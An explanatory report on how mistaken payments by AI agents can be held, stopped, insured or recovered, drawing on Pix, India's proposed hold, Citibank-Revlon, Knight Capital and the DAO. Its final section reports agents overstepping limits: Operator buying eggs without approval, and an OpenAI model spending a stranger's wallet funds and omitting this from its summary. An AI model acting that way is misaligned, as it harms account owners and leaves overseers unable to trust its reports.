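The 61% reduction also overstates what users would save, because it leaves out the premiums they paid. If the insurer added no markup, premiums would on average equal its payouts, so users as a group would gain only the collateral they received from providers. Providers would probably raise their fees to recover that collateral. Demands for collateral also prevented some jobs, which reduced failures by 12% to 23%, but some of those jobs would have succeeded.

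#### Pricing an agent's mistakes

Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* that insurers have no claims history for agents. They propose pricing each customer's task from a record of the agent's actions. Their risk score multiplies an action's other risks by its irreversibility, so an action that only reads data scores zero.

Shared faults are especially hard to insure. Suppose claims normally average $2 per customer, but there is a 1% chance that a bad software update raises the average to $200 for everyone. Under Xu and colleagues' formula, the insurer's cost per customer then has a standard deviation of about $20, no matter how many customers it signs up.

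Stopping an agent in time can prevent a loss that insurance would only move to someone else. Xu and colleagues tested this on 1,000 recorded runs of coding agents, using each agent's actions to decide when to intervene. Intervening this way cut the estimated average loss in the worst 5% of cases by 72%.

### Stopping an agent that has already paid

After a fault, an owner needs to know which payments an agent has made and whether more are on the way, and can't learn either just by pausing the agent. In the earlier example from *TrustBound*, a November 2026 paper, the hotel payment could still go through after the travel business paused its agent.

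TrustBound sends every payment through one trusted service, which follows three rules:

1. It records each payment before giving it permission to go ahead.
2. When the owner stops the agent, the service blocks new records and new permissions. Earlier permissions stay valid.
3. It treats the list as closed only when every recorded payment has either gone through or permanently lost its permission.

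The service records each payment before permitting it, so the list includes every payment that has completed or could still happen. After the block, the list can't grow. Once no permissions remain, no further payment can happen, and truthful reports from the provider show exactly which payments went through. The proof checker Lean accepted the argument.

The proof doesn't cancel anything. It establishes when the owner can safely assume that no more payments are coming, and it depends on five assumptions:

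- the agent cannot reach the service's keys or records
- no payment can bypass the service
- the service keeps its records in the right order, even after a crash
- the provider reports outcomes truthfully, and a cancelled payment never goes through later
- whoever checks the accounts receives the complete list.

The second assumption is the easiest to break. If the agent finds another card saved in a browser and pays with it, the service's records won't show the payment.

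The researchers tested the service in 864 simulated sequences of events, including lost replies and restarts. It closed the list in 768 cases and correctly left it open in the other 96, where a payment could still happen. Tests with several programs running at once revealed a bug, since fixed, in which an old status report arrived after a newer one and kept the accounts from closing. The researchers used a simulated payment provider and have not shown that a real one meets the assumptions.

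### Letting reversibility decide which payments wait

Delaying every payment would be wasteful, so some proposals base the amount of checking on how reversible each payment is. In *Runtime Control for AI Agents* (2026), developers label each action as reversible, compensable or irreversible. At the same level of doubt, the system might only monitor a reversible action but refer an irreversible one to a person. Software by Waghmare and Sufi sorts actions into five classes and by default asks for approval before any action in the last three.

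The earlier break-even calculation suggests a minimum size for payments worth holding. With the same error rate, cost of waiting and automatic check, a one-hour hold is worthwhile for payments above about $20 if the owner could recover nothing afterwards, or above about $200 if the owner could expect to recover 90% of the money. With no automatic check and a person who takes seven days on average to notice a mistake, a one-hour hold on an irreversible payment is worthwhile only above about $3,400.

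An agent could instantly pay a tenth of a cent for a report but delay a $4,000 transfer to a new recipient. A timelock with a cancel function could enforce that hold on a blockchain. The owner would also need a limit on the total of the small payments that skip the hold.

An agent can also test an irreversible payment by sending a small part of it first. *Authorizing AI Agents on Payment Rails That Don't Forgive*, a newsletter article, describes an agent that sends stablecoins to the right address on the wrong blockchain. The address is on the approved list, the amount is normal and a trial run succeeds, yet the recipient can't access the money. A tiny test payment would reveal this problem if the agent waited for the recipient to confirm it through a separate channel, but it wouldn't reveal a mistake in what the agent chose to buy, such as a booking for the wrong weekend.

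A business might prefer to budget for some losses, as it does with fraud. According to the article, this works when losses are independent, but one faulty agent can repeat the same mistake thousands of times before anyone notices. That is a good reason to limit total spending, but not to hold every payment.

These rules also depend on correct labels, so the software would need to read the booking terms as well as identify the payment rail.

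### What the protection costs

**Complexity.** Each added deadline, reserve or approval can fail, as TrustBound's bug shows. To reduce this risk, Mohammadkhani and colleagues limit their first version to one seller, one currency and one type of delivery evidence. Even so, a traveller who can pay by card gets authorization, refunds and a dispute process without new software, so escrow is most useful when the agent has to pay in stablecoins.

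**Locked capital.** A hotel that sells $10,000 of rooms a day and leaves 10% of sales in reserve for 30 days has $30,000 it can't use. An agent company that runs 100 currency exchanges of $10,000 at once, with 50% collateral, has to lock up $500,000. Insurers could ask reliable companies for less collateral, but a new company has no record yet.

An arbiter has to decide whether freelance work is good enough or whether a receipt is false. Sharma estimates that a human review costs $18, which makes sense for a $400 booking but not for a $5 purchase. Automated checks can replace the arbiter in simple cases, but confirming that a hotel issued a booking number doesn't show whether the traveller wanted those dates.

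**Sellers' reluctance.** Shopify promotes fast payment partly because waiting a week for money can threaten a business's survival. Escrow makes sellers wait, but it assures them before they deliver that the buyer's money is there. The Agentic Settlement Protocol can instead pay vetted sellers immediately and fund refunds from a reserve, but buyers then have to trust the operator that controls the reserve. Sellers of cheap data have little reason to accept either arrangement, while a hotel that already takes cards is used to refunds.

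### How much people use these systems

x402 has far more payments than real customers. Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, counted 136.7 million payments on the Base blockchain in the 280 days to 23 June 2026. They were worth $44.1 million, or about 32 cents each. About 21% were fictitious, such as wallets paying themselves, and another 64% stayed within linked groups of wallets. Only $187,861 demonstrably reached a service in x402's main catalogue, although independent commerce could have accounted for as much as $20.3 million.

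Some early volume also came from speculation, including small x402 payments that buyers made to create a meme coin, according to BIIA's *x402 Foundation Launches Under Linux Foundation With 40 Members*. Institutional support has grown faster than this commerce. PYMNTS's *40 Finance and Tech Giants Unite to Standardize Agentic Payments* reports that 40 organizations joined the foundation that took over x402's governance in July.

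Some agents already receive payments through escrow. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) describes how the Agent Commerce Protocol, a marketplace for agents' services, sends every job's payment through one shared escrow contract. The contract later pays the agent that did the work, minus fees for the platform and the evaluator. An x402 payment into this escrow produces the same blockchain event as a direct payment, so a count of x402 payments doesn't show how many had escrow protection.

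x402 itself adopted a specification for refundable payments on 13 May 2026, based on the Commerce Payments Protocol. A developer called A1igator had proposed it in *Add authCapture scheme specification*, and submitted code to implement it the next day. Shopify said that its own stablecoin checkout, which uses the Commerce Payments Protocol, was rolling out to millions of stores, but that measures availability to all shoppers, not use by agents. Request Network, a payment software provider, offers a similar escrow service to customers who ask for it.

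## What live payment systems show about recovering money

Brazil publishes the most direct evidence on how much money is recovered when people contest an instant payment. In 2025, banks there recovered on average 9.3% of the contested value. India considered a one-hour hold on larger transfers to stop mistakes earlier, but its central bank left the hold out of the draft rules it published in November 2026.

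Both countries were trying to stop fraud, in which the recipient takes the money and disappears. When an AI agent makes a mistake, the money often goes to an honest seller, who is easy to find but may owe no refund. Recovery rates for fraud are therefore a good guide to cases where a criminal tricks an agent, but a poor one for mistakes such as booking the wrong weekend.

### Why Pix recovered so little

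Pix has had a procedure for returning stolen money since 2021. The 9.3% figure comes from Banco Central do Brasil's *Aprimoramentos no Mecanismo Especial de Devolução* (2025), a set of slides dated 14 October, so it covers at most the first nine and a half months of the year. At that time, a claim went through four steps:

1. The victim's bank sent a fraud notice to the recipient's bank.
2. The recipient's bank blocked the disputed money still in the account and assessed the claim.
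3. If it accepted the claim, the victim's bank had up to 72 hours to request a return.
4. The recipient's bank sent back whatever money was available and marked its customer as a fraudster in the central directory of Pix accounts.

The procedure reached only the first account that received the money, and thieves quickly spread money across several accounts. If a thief had already emptied the first account, the victim got nothing, even if the money was still in a second account.

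A longer deadline would not have helped much. The victim's bank has up to 80 calendar days to open a fraud notice, according to a Banco Central do Brasil manual (2026), and most stolen money is gone well before then.

The earlier recovery formula also predicts a low recovery rate, about 5%, if fraud victims have the same reporting times, the chance of recovery again halves every three minutes, and the bank blocks the account as soon as the victim reports. The real rate was roughly twice that, probably because some thieves move more slowly than the formula assumes. But it was still low enough to suggest that the speed of the first report matters far more than the deadline for reporting.

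The 9.3% recovery rate covers all contested value, which may include claims that banks rejected because they found no fraud, so the rate for confirmed fraud could be higher.

Brazil also lets the recipient's bank act before anyone complains. If the bank suspects an incoming payment is fraudulent, it can block the money for up to 72 hours, then return it if it confirms fraud or release it if not. Banco Central do Brasil's *Relatório de Gestão do Pix 2023-2025* (2025) explains that banks could block only payments to individuals' accounts until September 2025, when they became able to block payments to companies too. The block works like a hold, except that the payer cannot cancel the payment just by asking.

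### Following the money through several accounts

The 2026 version of the procedure, MED 2.0, covers transfers beyond the first account. When a victim's bank opens a claim, the central directory traces later transfers, and an algorithm picks the ones most likely to have carried the stolen money. The directory then sends a fraud notice to every bank involved. Each bank blocks the money it can find and assesses its own customer.

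The central bank's slides give an example. A victim loses $1,000, and the thief's account is empty by the time the bank blocks it. The directory then asks for money from the other accounts in turn:

| Account | Money blocked | Returned to the victim | Total recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| The thief's | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| First mule | $200 | $200 | $200 |
| Second mule | $0 | $0 | $200 |
| Third mule | $50 | $50 | $250 |
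| Fourth mule | $800 | $750 | $1,000 |

A mule is someone whose account a criminal uses to move stolen money. Under the old procedure, this victim would have recovered nothing. The example shows how the procedure works when it goes well, but not how often that happens.

Banks can return money from an account only if fraud is confirmed for that account and for every account the money passed through on the way there. If a bank in the middle of the chain decides that its customer did nothing wrong, the victim cannot recover money that moved on from that customer's account, even if the banks that later received it confirm fraud.

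The same rule protects honest sellers. If a mule buys a phone with stolen money, the shop can keep the payment because it took no part in the fraud. The same choice between the shop and the victim arises in the Stanford proposal for reversible blockchain tokens, and Brazil's rule favours the shop. Tracing would therefore not recover money from an honest hotel that an agent had paid by mistake.

#### Results so far

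Banks could use the new procedure from 26 November 2025 and had to use it from 2 February 2026, but at first it traced only the original payment. In March, Banco Central do Brasil's *Fórum Pix* (2026) scheduled tracing across several accounts for 11 May and listed measures of the procedure's effectiveness as work in progress. Jornal de Brasília's *BC esclarece informação sobre Mecanismo Especial de Devolução 2 0* (2026) quotes the central bank confirming that this wider tracing had been running since 11 May.

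At a public forum on 26 November, the central bank presented the upgrade as one of its main achievements of 2026 (Domingues, 2026, *Banco Central anuncia novas funcionalidades e medidas de segurança para o Pix*). The announcement did not include a new recovery rate to compare with the 9.3%.

If recovery rises, some of the gain may come from faster reports instead of better tracing, because banks had to add the dispute button to their apps in October 2025, shortly before the new version became available. To separate the two effects, the central bank would need to publish how much money banks recovered from the first account and how much from later ones.

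### Money sent to the wrong person

The Pix procedure covers fraud and, according to Itabira Online, a bank's own operational errors, but it does not cover a payment to the wrong key.

If an agent sends R$2,000 to the wrong key, the money may sit in a stranger's account for weeks. That could make it much easier to recover than stolen money, which is usually gone. But the payer has no right to make the bank return it, while a fraud victim usually has a valid claim.

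The stranger can already choose to return the money through Pix, and the central bank plans to make this easier. Its 2027 agenda includes a tool for returning money that a payer sent by mistake, according to Domingues. This is the most relevant change on the Pix agenda for agents, but it is unclear from the announcement whether the recipient could refuse. If the recipient can refuse, the tool will resemble a request for return on FedNow. Otherwise, banks will need a way to tell a genuine mistake from a buyer's change of mind.

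Brazil's experience with the dispute button suggests this could be difficult. Within six months of making the button compulsory, the central bank concluded from early results that the button needed a review. It asked selected banks how to make the process clearer and more accurate, and how to prevent misuse. A button for mistaken payments would lead to more misuse, because a payer who regrets a purchase can easily call it an error.

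The signed mandates described earlier could help here, by showing the bank that the owner had named a different recipient.

### India's proposal to wait an hour

A proposal from India came closer than any of Brazil's rules to the earlier model's hold with free cancellation. In April 2026, the Reserve Bank of India proposed holding transfers of ₹10,000 or more (roughly $100) at the payer's bank for an hour. The bank would provisionally debit the account, and the payer could cancel for any reason. If a payment looked unusual, the bank would explain why and ask the payer to confirm it.

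Reported digital payment fraud in India grew from 260,000 cases in 2021 to 2.8 million in 2025. Its value rose about 42-fold over the same period, to ₹229 billion. The central bank attributed most of this fraud to criminals who persuade people to make payments themselves, and noted that little of the money comes back.

#### Choosing a threshold

Payments above ₹10,000 made up about 45% of reported fraud cases but 98.5% of their value. The average case above the threshold was therefore about 80 times as large as the average case below it. A hold on only the payments above ₹10,000 could cover nearly all of the money while applying to fewer than half of the cases.

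The central bank also considered requiring extra approval for some transfers above ₹50,000, which accounted for nearly 92% of the value of reported fraud. Raising the threshold fivefold to this level would have left out only another 6.5% of the value while delaying fewer legitimate payments.

These percentages measure how much fraud the hold would have delayed. Some of that fraud could still have succeeded, because a victim who still believed the criminal after an hour would have let the payment go through. An agent's mistakes may also be spread differently across payment sizes than fraud is. For example, an agent that repeatedly orders ₹500 of unwanted supplies would never trigger the hold.

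Brazil's figures suggest that a threshold could limit delays to a small share of everyday payments. In 2025, 21% of Pix payments between individuals and 8% of those from individuals to businesses were for R$200 (roughly $40) or more.

#### What the hold left out

The proposal exempted merchant payments, recurring payments and cheques. Merchant payments typically have chargebacks, and the central bank also pointed out that merchants are vetted before they can accept payments.

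The merchant exemption makes sense for fraud but leaves some agent mistakes uncovered. A ₹30,000 deposit that an agent sent to the wrong landlord could be cancelled within the hour, but a payment of the same amount for the wrong hotel dates could not, because the hotel is a merchant.

Payers could also have skipped the wait by whitelisting a particular payment or recipient. That would have spared regular payments, such as those to a family member, from the delay, but the central bank acknowledged that criminals might persuade victims to use the whitelist. An agent that can add recipients to the whitelist can remove the hold from its own mistaken payment without anyone persuading it.

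One remedy is to delay changes to the protection. In a separate proposal to have a trusted person approve a customer's large transfers, the central bank wanted a 24-hour wait before the customer could replace that person. The same wait for whitelist changes would give an owner a day to notice an agent's change before it took effect.

Singapore already uses delays in this more selective way. The Reserve Bank of India describes a cooling-off period there of at least 12 hours, during which banks may suspend or limit outgoing payments. It follows risky actions, such as setting up digital banking on a new device, resetting important credentials or making a first transfer to a new recipient. This could work well for an agent that pays the same ten suppliers every month, but an agent that often buys from new sellers would constantly face delays.

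### The case against the hold

The most forceful objection came from Bansal (2026), a former chief executive of the central bank's innovation hub. In *Don’t Build Speed Bumps on India’s Digital Expressway*, Bansal argued that criminals often work on their victims for days or weeks, so an extra hour would rarely change a victim's mind, while millions of honest users would have to wait. Bansal saw mule accounts as the real problem and wanted financial penalties for banks that open them through careless identity checks.

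Much of this argument does not apply to agents. The owner of an agent that has paid the wrong landlord is not under a criminal's influence and would probably cancel as soon as they saw the alert. A one-hour hold could therefore work better for agents than for scam victims but, as in the earlier model, only if people read the alert quickly or an independent automatic check is in place.

The objection about mule accounts applies to agents only when the recipient is a criminal. Better identity checks would make it harder for a fraudulent page to collect money from an agent, but they would not affect payments to an honest stranger or hotel.

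The central bank acknowledged that banks would need new systems to queue and cancel payments, that users might not understand why only some payments were delayed, and that delays would undermine the main attraction of an instant payment system. It did not estimate how large these drawbacks would be, so its figures are not enough to judge whether the hold would have been worthwhile.

### Limits and approvals instead of a delay

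The draft rules of November 2026 followed public feedback on the April paper. They leave out the one-hour hold and rely mostly on controls that customers set for themselves, according to Business Standard's *RBI proposes greater customer control over digital payments to curb fraud* (2026). The public has until 14 December to comment.

Under the draft, customers could limit the size of each payment, the amount sent to each recipient and the total spent in a day. They could also turn off a payment channel completely or at certain hours. Unlike a hold, these limits protect an agent's owner even if nobody is watching. If an agent with a daily limit of ₹5,000 malfunctioned unnoticed for a week, its owner could lose up to ₹35,000, but no more. The limits also treat correct and mistaken payments of the same size alike.

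Brazil has used a similar limit since November 2024. Pix payments from a device the customer has not registered are limited to R$200 each and R$1,000 a day in total. The rule targets stolen credentials, but it would also cap losses from an agent running on an unregistered device.

#### A second person's approval

India's draft keeps a voluntary version of the trusted-person proposal. Customers could require a trusted person's approval within an hour for transfers above a chosen amount, according to Free Press Journal's *RBI Proposes 'Stop Switch' To Block Digital Banking Debits Instantly* (2026). The rules are due to take effect on 1 July 2027.

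Under the abandoned hold, a payment would go through after an hour unless someone cancelled it, while a payment that requires approval should not go through without it. If an agent made a mistaken transfer at 3 am, the hold might expire before anyone woke up. The approval rule would stop the transfer, but it could also delay a correct and urgent one. In April, the central bank had listed such delays as a drawback.

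Approval works only if the trusted person can recognise the mistake. A spouse who knows the travel dates might reject a hotel booking for the wrong weekend if the request shows the dates, but would have no reason to object if it showed only the hotel's name and the amount.

#### The stop switch

The draft also includes a "stop switch" that blocks all new payments from an account. While it is on, nobody can set up new recurring payments or connect the account to a new app on UPI, India's instant payment network. Bansal had called for a similar switch, but one that would also alert the receiving banks.

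An owner could use the switch to stop a malfunctioning agent without first working out what went wrong. But existing recurring payments would continue, so the owner would still have to cancel any subscription the agent had started. The switch also doesn't bring back money that has left the account. It limits the damage from a repeated mistake, so it is most valuable when someone notices the first few payments quickly.

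### Separating delay from reimbursement

UK banks can delay suspicious payments, which can keep money out of a criminal's hands. They must also reimburse most scam victims, but this moves the loss to the banks after the money has gone.

Suppose a criminal steals £1,000 and the two banks refund the victim in full. If the banks recovered money at Brazil's 2025 rate, they would get £93 back from the criminal and bear the other £907 themselves. The victim gets the full £1,000 however much the banks recover, so a high reimbursement rate is not evidence that delays work or that banks can recover stolen money.

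Comparing UK fraud losses before and after the delay power would not isolate the power's effect either. Regulations created the power in 2024, and the reimbursement duty began that October. The duty gives banks a reason to block more payments, because they now pay for many of the scams they miss. A fall in losses could come from longer delays, more blocked payments or criminals moving elsewhere.

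A better test would compare similar suspicious payments, some held and some not, under the same reimbursement rules. It would count how many payers cancelled during the hold, how many of the cancelled payments were fraudulent and how many correct payments the hold disrupted.

The UK's 72-hour delay is also much narrower than India's proposed hold, because the bank can use it only when it suspects fraud, and the payer cannot ask for time to check an ordinary purchase. The bank must tell the payer why it is holding the money, and it may contact the recipient's bank or the police in the meantime.

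### Which agent mistakes these systems would catch

The table shows how the three approaches would treat a payment large enough to meet India's proposed threshold, assuming the agent had permission to pay.

| Agent's mistake | Pix return procedure | India's proposed hold | UK payment delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fraudulent page tricks the agent into paying a criminal's personal account | Probably covered, if money remains | Owner can cancel within an hour | Possible, if the bank suspects fraud |
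| The agent pays a stranger's personal account | Not covered | Owner can cancel within an hour | No |
| The agent books the wrong weekend at an honest hotel | Not covered | Exempt, because the hotel is a merchant | No |

India's hold would have covered the widest range of mistakes because the payer could cancel without giving a reason. It would not have covered the hotel booking, but only because of the merchant exemption, which a bank or wallet could leave out of a hold designed for agents.

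None of these systems suits agents' smallest payments. A human review, which Sharma estimates at $18, would cost about 56 times as much as the average x402 payment of 32 cents. Automatically tracing every small payment would also add a lot of work to recover little money, so Brazil's new procedure lets banks set a minimum size for the transfers it traces.

An owner could still make one claim for many small payments. If a faulty agent bought the same 32-cent report 10,000 times from one seller, the total would be $3,200, enough to justify a person's time. The owner would need a complete list of the payments and a seller or payment service willing to treat them as a single mistake. If the money had gone to thousands of different sellers, a spending limit set beforehand would probably be the only affordable protection.

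## Large mistakes that were and were not undone

Citigroup and the stablecoin issuer Paxos have each undone an error of tens or hundreds of trillions of dollars within hours, because the money never left their books. Much smaller sums that did leave took weeks of public argument or years in court to recover, and some were never recovered. Documented payment mistakes by AI agents are tiny in comparison, but their outcomes also depended on whether anyone could still take the money back when the mistake was discovered.

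### Citibank's payment to Revlon's lenders

According to the law firm Herrick (2022), Citibank meant to send $7.8 million of interest to lenders of the cosmetics company Revlon on 11 August 2020. The bank instead sent almost $900 million, repaying the entire loan mostly with its own money.

According to the federal trial court's ruling (Southern District of New York, 2021), Citibank's loan software could make this interest payment only if staff entered it as a full repayment and redirected the principal to an internal account. Staff had to fill in three fields to redirect the principal, but they filled in only one. Three people approved the payment, and the principal went to the lenders. Citibank noticed the error the next day.

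By then, Citibank could not cancel the wires without the recipients' agreement. Some lenders returned about $385 million, but a group of fund managers refused to return more than $500 million, according to the law firm Choate (2022).

The managers relied on a defence called discharge for value. It lets a creditor keep a mistaken payment that settles a genuine debt, as long as the creditor had no reason to suspect a mistake. The trial court therefore asked what the lenders should have realised when the money arrived. In February 2021 it found that they had believed in good faith that Revlon was repaying early, and it let them keep the money. The judge thought it would have been almost irrational to suspect a bank like Citibank of an unprecedented error of nearly $1 billion.

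Errors on a similar scale had happened before. Dickinson Law's *“Bank Error in Your Favor” Only Works in Monopoly* (2022) mentions five publicly known mistaken wires since 2014, each for hundreds of millions of dollars. A brief in the appeal urged the court not to put finality ahead of fairness in such cases.

The appeal court overturned the decision on 8 September 2022, in the Second Circuit's *Citibank v. Brigade* (2022). It gave two independent reasons:

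- The lenders should have suspected a mistake. Investors doubted Revlon's solvency so much that its debt was trading at 20 to 30 cents on the dollar, so a full early repayment should have looked strange.
- New York law protects a creditor in this way only if the debt is already due, and Revlon's loan was not due for another three years.

Herrick reads the decision as requiring the lenders to return about $500 million. Citibank noticed within a day that the money was missing, but needed more than two years of litigation to establish its right to it.

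The second reason matters for agents that pay bills. Suppose a company's agent pays a $50,000 invoice a year early. Under the appeal court's reading, the supplier could not use this defence to keep the money. But if the invoice was already due and the agent paid it from the wrong account, the supplier probably could use it. A duplicate payment is a different case, because the first payment has already settled the debt.

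Holding the payment until the next business day might have given Citibank time to catch its error at little cost. At 5% annual interest, holding $7.8 million for a day costs about $1,070. With $500 million at stake, such holds would be worthwhile if they stopped one such error in about 470,000 payments of $7.8 million. Citibank could also have started the payment a day early so that the lenders didn't have to wait.

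### Two errors that stayed inside the company

In April 2024, Citigroup credited a customer's account with $81 trillion instead of $280. Gandel and Franklin (2025) revealed the error ten months later in *Citigroup erroneously credited client account with $81tn in ‘near miss’*. An employee had entered the payment on a rarely used backup screen, where the amount field already contained 15 zeros that the employee needed to delete.

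That employee and a second person who checked the payment both missed the error. A third employee found it 90 minutes after the payment was processed, and the bank reversed it several hours later, according to CBS News' *Citi mistakenly credits $81 trillion to customer account*. No money left the bank, so Citigroup could correct its own records without asking another bank and didn't need a right of reversal.

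Quartz reports that the third employee noticed a problem with the bank's account balances. This suggests that if a bank keeps a waiting payment off its books during a hold, staff who check balances won't see the error until the hold ends. India's abandoned proposal would have avoided this by provisionally debiting the payer's account at the start of the hour.

The credit was also easier to find because it was so large. An agent that pays $4,000 for a $400 hotel room won't noticeably change a bank's balances, and the hotel could spend the extra $3,600 within 90 minutes.

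Paxos made a similar error on a blockchain. On 15 October 2025 it created $300 trillion of PYUSD, the dollar stablecoin it issues for PayPal (Bloomberg's *Paxos Mistakenly Issues $300 Trillion of PayPal Stablecoin* (2025)). That was more than twice the world's annual economic output. Paxos destroyed the tokens 22 minutes later, according to American Banker's *Paxos mints, burns $300 trillion in PayPal stablecoin error*.

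The order of the transactions suggests what Paxos was trying to do. According to DL News, the company:

1. destroyed $300 million of PYUSD
2. created $300 trillion
3. destroyed the $300 trillion
4. created $300 million.

Paxos called this a technical error during an internal transfer. It had apparently meant to create $300 million at step 2, but created exactly a million times that amount.

The blockchain doesn't reverse payments, but Paxos could undo the error because the tokens had stayed in its own wallets and it had the power to destroy them. A program that compared each new batch of tokens with the company's dollar reserves could have prevented the error without a delay.

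### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, a large US share-trading firm, received 212 small orders from customers. Its order router, the software that passes orders to exchanges, responded by sending out millions of orders. In 45 minutes Knight made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, covering over 397 million shares, according to the SEC order against the firm.

A technician had failed to copy new code to one of the router's eight servers. Old code on that server kept sending orders because it didn't register that Knight had already filled the customers' requests. Knight's systems had emailed staff about a router error before the market opened, but the SEC found that nobody acted on the messages. After trading began, staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which made things worse.

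#### Why most of the trades stood

The trades were not due to settle until Monday 6 August, three business days later. Almost no money or shares had changed hands when Knight stopped the router, but every trade was already binding.

Knight could get its trades cancelled only under the exchanges' rules on clearly erroneous trades, which generally applied the 30% price threshold to errors across many stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold another $3.15 billion that it did not own. It lost more than $460 million on these positions, or about 7% of their combined value, so most of the unintended trades were probably well short of the 30% threshold.

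The rule protected the traders on the other side of Knight's trades. Suppose a pension fund sold shares to Knight at 9:45 and used the proceeds to buy other shares at 9:50. Cancelling the first trade would have returned shares the fund no longer wanted and taken away the money it needed to pay for the second purchase. A longer settlement period would not have solved this problem, because traders start relying on a trade within minutes.

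Knight therefore had to sell the shares it had bought and buy back those it had sold short. The days before settlement gave the firm time to reduce its positions and find cash. It still came close to bankruptcy, and the SEC later fined it $12 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013).

Knight lost an average of about $10 million for each minute the router ran. The SEC criticised Knight for having no control that compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it. Such a check would have shown millions of orders going out for 212 coming in. Knight also had no automatic limit to stop orders once its total exposure became too large. Both controls would work just as well for a trading agent, regardless of when its trades settled.

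### The DAO and its four-week delay

The DAO was an investment fund run by a program on the Ethereum blockchain. On 17 June 2016, an attacker exploited a flaw that let them repeat a withdrawal many times in a single transaction. The attacker took about $50 million worth of ether, Ethereum's currency, according to the DAO Wiki.

People noticed the theft while it was still under way. Ethereum's co-founder announced it the same day in *CRITICAL UPDATE Re* (Buterin, 2016) and explained that the attacker couldn't withdraw the money yet. The ether had gone into a "child DAO", a new fund with the same rules as the original. Those rules prevented withdrawals for about four weeks. Many accounts give 28 days, while a Q&A from the time, preserved in the AI Incident Database, gives 27.

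#### How people used the delay

The delay kept the ether in one place while Ethereum's users argued over what to do, but it gave nobody a right to cancel. Meanwhile, a group of friendly hackers used the same flaw to move the rest of the fund's money, originally worth about $100 million, out of the attacker's reach.

Developers first proposed a soft fork, a software change that would make the network refuse any transaction moving the stolen ether. They planned to activate it on 30 June. On 28 June, researchers warned in Hacking Distributed (2016) that attackers could exploit the change to overload the network, and developers abandoned it. The attacker still had to wait at least 17 days to move the ether.

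The second plan was a hard fork, which would rewrite the record of who owned the ether. The network adopted it on 20 July and moved nearly 12 million ether from the funds of both the attacker and the friendly hackers into a contract that refunded investors.

The length of the delay made a large difference. A two-week delay would have ended on 1 July, just after the first plan collapsed. Even the actual delay ran out around 15 July, five days before the hard fork. The money was still there because the attacker could only start the withdrawal process then, and completing it would have taken longer.

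#### The dispute over intervening

*DAO Wars* (Szilágyi, 2016), posted on the Ethereum Foundation's blog a week after the theft, described how hard it was to reach agreement when many people wanted an immediate hard fork and others questioned whether there was a problem to fix. The fund's program had run as written, and some users thought that reversing the result would make every payment on the network depend on majority opinion. Some of them rejected the hard fork and kept running the original ledger, now called Ethereum Classic, where the theft was never reversed.

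The amount of money at stake helps explain why most users accepted such an extreme step, which nobody would take to reverse a mistake as small as a $400 hotel booking. A computer scientist who had warned about the fund's flaws recalled in Fortune (2026) that the attacker controlled 5% of all ether and that another 10% remained at risk.

### Mistakes by AI agents

#### A purchase without approval

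In February 2025, Geoffrey Fowler of The Washington Post asked Operator, OpenAI's web-browsing agent, to find the cheapest dozen eggs available for delivery. Operator, which had access to his grocery delivery account, bought a carton for $31.43, including fees, and the eggs were delivered to his door.

OpenAI had said that Operator should ask for approval before submitting an order. It told The Washington Post that the agent had made a mistake and fallen short of its safeguards, and promised stricter confirmation requirements. That didn't undo the purchase, and Fowler paid for it. He might have been able to cancel the order if he had noticed before a shopper collected the eggs, but once they arrived, the shop had done everything it promised.

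*OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be 'safe and easy to use'* (Constantin, 2026) describes a wallet that lets agents buy things but requires a Face ID check for each purchase. OpenAI's earlier agent, Operator, had to decide for itself when to ask for approval. Because the wallet's check happens on the user's phone, outside the agent's control, it should stop an unrequested purchase even when the agent fails to recognise that it needs permission, although the user can still approve the wrong item.

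#### The Lobstar Wilde transfer

In February 2026, Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee, launched Lobstar Wilde, an experimental trading agent with a crypto wallet and the goal of turning $50,000 into $1 million. A stranger on X asked it for 4 SOL, the currency of the Solana blockchain, to pay for an uncle's tetanus treatment. The agent sent him all its holdings of a memecoin (a token with little use beyond speculation), worth about $441,000.

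Two sources explain the error differently. The OECD incident monitor entry *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026) attributes it to the agent misunderstanding a request for a small donation. SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed* attributes it to a session reset, after which the agent lost track of what it owned. The second explanation would make the case more like a duplicate payment after a lost message, because the agent acted on out-of-date information about its own account.

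Pash had no way to recall the tokens on the blockchain, so getting them back depended on the stranger's goodwill. The loss may have been smaller than it looked, since selling so much of a thinly traded token usually pushes down its price. Whichever explanation is right, a limit on each transfer would have prevented most of the loss. If the wallet had let the agent give away at most 1% of its holdings a day, the first mistake would have cost about $4,400.

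#### A payment that nobody noticed for three months

The best-documented recent case occurred in late June 2026, when an internal OpenAI model was updating a crypto trading app and needed funds on a test network, where developers try out software using ether with no market value. Its instructions gave it no funded wallet and no permission to use anyone else's. Wright (2026) reports in *AI Agent Hacked Into Crypto Wallet and Stole Funds, OpenAI Says* that the model gained access to a stranger's wallet and spent funds from it anyway.

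The model reasoned beforehand that using the funds would do no harm because they had no real value. Its summary of the finished task left out the wallet. OpenAI found the transaction on 25 September, about three months later, when it extended its monitoring to records of earlier activity.

With real money, a one-hour or one-day hold would have expired long before anyone found the payment. The 60 days that a US consumer's bank usually has to return an unauthorized debit would also have passed. A 120-day card dispute period would still have been open, and the wallet's owner would have had a strong claim because they never gave the model any authority. But on a live blockchain, they could only have asked OpenAI to repay them.

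#### A wallet that refilled itself

A less well-documented case shows how an automatic payment can defeat a spending limit. *The token wallet that refilled itself* (Churchill, 2026), a company blog post from August, describes a software executive whose agent spent $1,000 on AI usage credits over a weekend. The agent's wallet charged the executive's card another $1,000 whenever it was empty.

There was little to reverse, because the AI provider had supplied the computing that the agent used. The executive considered an occasional surprise of this size worth the time the agent saved. Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?* advises people to give an agent a separate account with a limited balance. This case shows that a limited balance gives no protection if the account refills automatically.

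#### What banks have seen

Larger agent mistakes may be happening inside ordinary bank accounts. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* in October that large US banks had detected outside agents in customers' accounts, usually logged in with the customer's permission, and that some appeared to be exceeding their instructions. Mills relied on unnamed sources and gave no loss figures, and Morgan Stanley said it had not observed rogue agents on its platforms.

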